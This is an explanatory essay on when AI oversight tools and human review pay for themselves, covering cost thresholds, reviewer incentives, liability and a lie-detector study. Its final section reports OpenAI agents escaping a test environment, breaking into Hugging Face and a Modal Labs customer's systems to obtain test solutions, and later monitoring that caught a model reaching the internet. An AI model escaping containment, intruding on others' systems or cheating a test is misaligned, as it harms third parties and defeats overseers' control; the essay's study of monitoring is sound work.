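Suppose 1% of outputs contain an error. The tool detects 60% of the errors and flags 2% of the sound outputs, and reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors. Each review costs $10, and the tool costs 5 cents per output. Out of 10,000 outputs, the tool flags 60 errors and 198 sound outputs. Reviewing them costs $2,580, running the tool costs $500, and reviewers correct 48 errors. Each correction costs about $64, so the tool is worth having only if an error does more than $64 of damage.

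The company could instead have people review every output without the tool. If they also corrected 80% of errors, they would correct 80 instead of 48, but the review would cost $100,000. The 32 extra corrections would cost about $3,000 each, so full review is better only when an error costs more than that.

| Change to the example | Tool pays above this loss per error | Full review is better above |
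|---|---|---|
| None | $64 | $3,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 10% | $229 | $2,800 |
| Base rate of 0.1% | $533 | $30,500 |
| Detection rate of 30% | $116 | $1,700 |
| Reviewers correct 40% of the errors they see | $128 | $6,100 |
| Each review costs $50 | $279 | $15,200 |
| Running cost of 50 cents | $158 | $2,900 |

The last column is probably too favourable to full review. Reviewers find an error in 23% of flagged outputs but in only 1% of all outputs, so it is harder to stay alert when reading everything. Full review corrects more errors than the tool only if reviewers correct more than 48% of all errors. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If a company's reviewers did no better, full review would be worse than the tool however much an error cost.

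### Errors that existing checks miss

Only errors that would otherwise have done harm should count towards the tool's benefit. Suppose the company's ordinary tests would later have caught 50 of the 60 errors that the tool flags. Reviewers correct 8 of the remaining 10, at a cost of $385 per correction instead of $64. The tool's detection rate is still 60%, so testing the tool alone would not reveal the difference. A company can measure the overlap by running the tool alongside its existing checks and counting the errors that only the tool finds.

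An oversight tool also provides less benefit when a cheaper method can prevent the same errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines a program that uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. A second program estimates the chance that each prediction is wrong and decides whether to send it to an expert. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to each review and 3 to each false alarm, then varied the penalty for missing a warm day.

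When a miss counted as a loss of 5, using the expert led to a slightly higher loss than relying on the predictions alone, at 0.275 per day compared with 0.268. With the expert, the loss was 19.2% lower when a miss counted as 10, and 78.4% lower when it counted as 100. But in the comparison at 100, the program without an expert predicted a warm day only when the chance was above 50%, even though a miss counted far more than a false alarm. Lowering that threshold reduced the program's loss to 0.596 per day, compared with 0.567 for the system with an expert, so nearly all of the 78.4% reduction was possible without any review.

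A simpler rule sent predictions to the expert when the original program had low confidence, and its loss was only 0.416. The more complex system was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simpler rule.

These results assume that the expert is always right. Yu and colleagues calculate that review makes the final decisions more accurate only if the expert is right more than 93% of the time, because the program is that accurate on the cases it sends to review. The study used illustrative costs and a simulated expert, so it is better evidence of how the trade-off works than of the size of any saving.

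### Published rules for when review pays

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for software that extracts figures from invoices and bank statements. Let q be the chance that a figure is correct, e the chance that it is wrong after a person has reviewed it, and c the cost of the review. Review pays only when

q < 1 − e − c/L.

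In the worked example, a flagged output has a 77% chance of being correct before review and a 4.7% chance of being wrong after it. By this rule, reviewing the output pays when an error costs more than $54. This is lower than the $64 threshold for buying the tool because the rule leaves out the cost of running it. If an error costs $60, a company that has already paid for the tool should review the outputs it flags, but a company without the tool should not buy it.

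Review can also add errors. If reviewers overlook some errors and introduce others, so that 2% of figures are wrong after review, then reviewing figures that were 99% correct doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, which makes the review harmful even if it is free.

The base rate may be the hardest number to establish for a reliable system. Lonkar shows that a company needs about 3,000 outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This assumes the outputs are independent, but invoices from one supplier often share a layout that causes the same mistake. The paper is purely theoretical, so a company would have to measure its reviewers' error rate itself.

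In regulated firms, the cost of checking AI output may limit its use more than its accuracy does. Ahuja (2026) tested this idea in *The Checking Problem* on six financial document tasks, using four AI models in three set-ups. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a demonstration that required one correct run on one case. Only 32 passed a stricter test of accuracy, consistency, genuine citations and informative confidence scores.

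Ahuja then estimated how much output people would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. With a plain set-up that gave no confidence scores, they had to review everything. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to review 49%. Having the AI also check its own work reduced this to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. But errors stayed below 1% in only 17 of 20 cases with citations and confidence scores, and in 16 of 20 when self-checking was added.

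Accuracy still mattered, since it was a problem in 22 of the 25 combinations that passed the demonstration but failed the stricter test. The figure of 100% also depends on the study's method, which lets a reviewer skip an item only if the AI's stated confidence in it is high enough. On the simplest task, copying fixed fields from fund documents, accuracy rounded to 100%. A company with a long record of such results could skip most reviews without confidence scores.

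Confidence scores that let people check less of an AI's work save the most time when checking takes almost as long as doing the work. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand. If checking the AI's version takes 5 minutes, the company saves 15 minutes per task even when people check everything, and scores that reduce checking to 49% save another 2.5 minutes on average. If checking takes 18 minutes, checking everything saves only 2 minutes per task, but the same scores save another 9. Good confidence scores may be hardest to get for such work. When the AI summarised long company filings, the scores had an AUC of only 0.52.

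A tool that meets the adoption condition on one kind of material may fail it on another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a language model's internal activity. Answers it flags go to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one. When catching 90% of deceptive answers, a detector trained on material similar to the test data also flagged 0.3% of honest answers from one model and 1.9% from another. Detectors trained on other data sets flagged between 3.7% and 67% of honest answers.

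If the other figures in the worked example stay the same, a detector with a 0.3% false-alarm rate pays for itself once an error costs $24. At a 67% rate, an error would have to cost about $940. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting flagged answers without review. This worked almost as well when false alarms were rare, but it doesn't solve the problem of poor detectors, because each false alarm discards a good answer.

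### Paying people to stay vigilant

The adoption condition treats the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct as fixed, but that share depends on how carefully they look, which an employer usually can't see. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to check an AI system's work costs more as the system becomes more reliable.

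Suppose careful checking takes $10 worth of effort per output and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI makes errors in 10% of outputs, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI makes errors in only 1% of outputs, checking raises the chance by 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,250, and a reviewer who checks nothing would still collect it 99% of the time.

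*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the average payment needed to sustain the reviewer's effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated bonuses may slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Checking a random sample of the reviewer's work doesn't help, because the AI is nearly always right in the sample too.

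Their solution is to plant errors in some outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. With planted errors in 5% of outputs, a bonus of $250 is enough in the example above, since careful checking earns 0.05 × 0.80 × $250 = $10 per output. The bonus no longer depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. But reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer must make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

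A good oversight tool also reduces the bonus needed to motivate careful review. In the worked example, 23% of flagged outputs contain an error, so a bonus of about $54 for each correct output is enough to motivate careful review of the flags, compared with $1,250 for review of everything. False alarms raise the necessary bonus as well as taking time to read. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, only about 6% of flagged outputs contain an error, and the bonus rises to $219.

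Wharton says that companies may respond to this problem by delaying adopting AI, relying on it without human checks, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) also finds, in a theoretical model, that better AI can raise the pay needed to motivate workers, because projects are more likely to succeed even when workers make no effort.

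*Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes some experimental evidence for this loss of attention. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters assessed résumés with AI advice of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI were more alert and improved with practice.

The theory assumes that people care only about money and effort, and that employers can reward only results. But an employer who can see which records a reviewer opened could reward the checking itself. Professional pride may also keep some people careful, although Wharton doubts it is enough. AI reviewers don't need a bonus, but they can still check too little, as Lijo's reviewer did when told that errors were rare.

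### Better flags or more people to act on them

A company could also hire more reviewers with the money it would spend on a better tool. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) studies a similar choice in public programmes, such as tutoring for students who may drop out. A school could predict more accurately which students would benefit, or tutor more students.

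If the benefits follow a bell curve, the value of a small increase in capacity relative to an equally small improvement in prediction is

γ/α,

where γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefits that the prediction explains and α is the share of people the programme can serve. Suppose a prediction explains 9% of the variation, so γ is 0.3, and the programme can serve 2% of people. Extra capacity is then 15 times as valuable, and expanding it is the better investment unless it costs more than 15 times as much.

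That result doesn't directly apply to AI oversight. Perdomo assumes that a large share of people would benefit and that the programme can't reach them all. In the worked example, only 1% of outputs contain an error, and reviewing any of the others wastes $10. Better prediction therefore matters more for a reviewer than for a tutoring programme.

We can use the adoption condition to compare the options. If an error costs $500, raising the tool's detection rate from 60% to 70% saves 39 cents per output. Raising the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct from 80% to 90% saves 30 cents, and halving the false-alarm rate saves 10 cents. If an error costs $100, the same changes save 7, 6 and 10 cents, so halving the false-alarm rate saves the most.

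All these figures hold only if someone reads every flag. If reviewers have time for only half the flags and an error costs $500, paying for enough reviewers to read the rest saves about $1.07 per output after the cost of their time. A company with a backlog of unread flags should therefore usually clear it before paying for a more accurate tool.

### When other people bear the loss

A company deciding whether to buy a tool will normally count only the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose an error costs $300, of which the company bears $50 and its customers bear the rest. The tool would save $1.13 per output overall, but the company won't buy it because $50 is below the $64 threshold. It would buy the tool if it bore at least 21% of the loss.

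A company that pays for reviews while other people bear the harm from missed problems may adopt no tool at all, or set the threshold so high that the tool flags very little. This is the reverse of the wildfire case, where the public bears the burden of false alarms.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check its work, while the employer judges the results. A worker who saves time by skipping checks but bears little of the loss from an error will check less than the employer wants.

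Liability rules can make a company count more of the harm. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, study how to design them when a manufacturer sells an algorithm to an operator whose use of it may harm someone else. The manufacturer chooses the algorithm's quality and price, so whoever designs the rules has to consider its incentives as well as the operator's.

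Lawmakers can also tie penalties to measured error rates, as the 2025 law on food benefits does. A rule that only requires a person to approve each output may achieve less. Wharton warns that such rules can create an illusion of control if nobody changes how reviewers are paid and held accountable.

### OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, and much of the harm fell outside OpenAI. The agents were supposed to solve the test's problems themselves, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions from its database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed the environment of a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

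OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that reviewed the work of its internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). But RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that research tests often lack the safeguards that protect customers. The company runs its tests of cyber skills without the filters that block dangerous requests, because they would interfere with the measurement. OpenAI may also have expected an error inside an isolated environment to do little harm. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the company ran its checker for Codex on recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous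 actions in each.

Better detection might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already received warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the test continued. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack to 8–13 July, so OpenAI had at least 11 days to respond to the June alert. An alert that leads to no action has a k of zero in the adoption condition, so it saves nothing.

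After the breach, OpenAI said it would use significantly more computing power to monitor its models' chains of thought, the text in which they work through a task. By late October, its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, as well as every test and reinforcement-learning run with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company also monitors most work with somewhat less capable models.

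OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after an earlier problem too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In both cases, OpenAI learned more from the failure about how often such errors happen and how much harm they might do. The breach also gave it a stronger private reason to act, although the public record doesn't show how much of the change came from concern for outsiders rather than for its own business.

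The new system works in layers, which keeps its costs down. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a first layer that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then examine that model's reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the full record before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI's security staff use a similar arrangement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI handles almost all initial security alerts before analysts see them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

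Suppose the worked example adds a second layer that costs 50 cents for each output the first layer flags. This layer dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real errors flagged. The tool then pays for itself once an error costs about $32, instead of $64, even though it catches fewer errors.

OpenAI tested its system by replaying the records of the July breach. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. But the company already knew what that attack looked like when it expanded its monitoring, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different one. RBC-Ukraine reports that analysts from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses during three weeks of testing.

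An incident in September was a better test because it happened during real training. A model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The fast response is a clear improvement on June, but one success can't establish a detection rate, and The Tribune gives no figures for false alarms or running costs. A signal may also become less useful if the model being monitored adapts to it.

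Monitoring can be worthwhile even if such breaches are extremely rare. Suppose one agent run in a million would cause a serious breach. With the other figures from the worked example, a tool with a 0.1% false-alarm rate pays for itself if a breach costs more than about $125,000. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about $520,000. A serious breach could cost far more than either amount. But by Lonkar's formula, a company would need about three million runs without a breach to be confident that the risk was below one in a million. Before an incident, the company can easily assume that the risk is too small to justify the expense.

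Rules that require companies to report incidents could help others learn about these risks before they suffer a breach themselves, but the rules may not cover systems that a company uses only internally. The model behind most of the July attack was an unreleased OpenAI research model, and The Next Web reports that European reporting rules may not apply to it.
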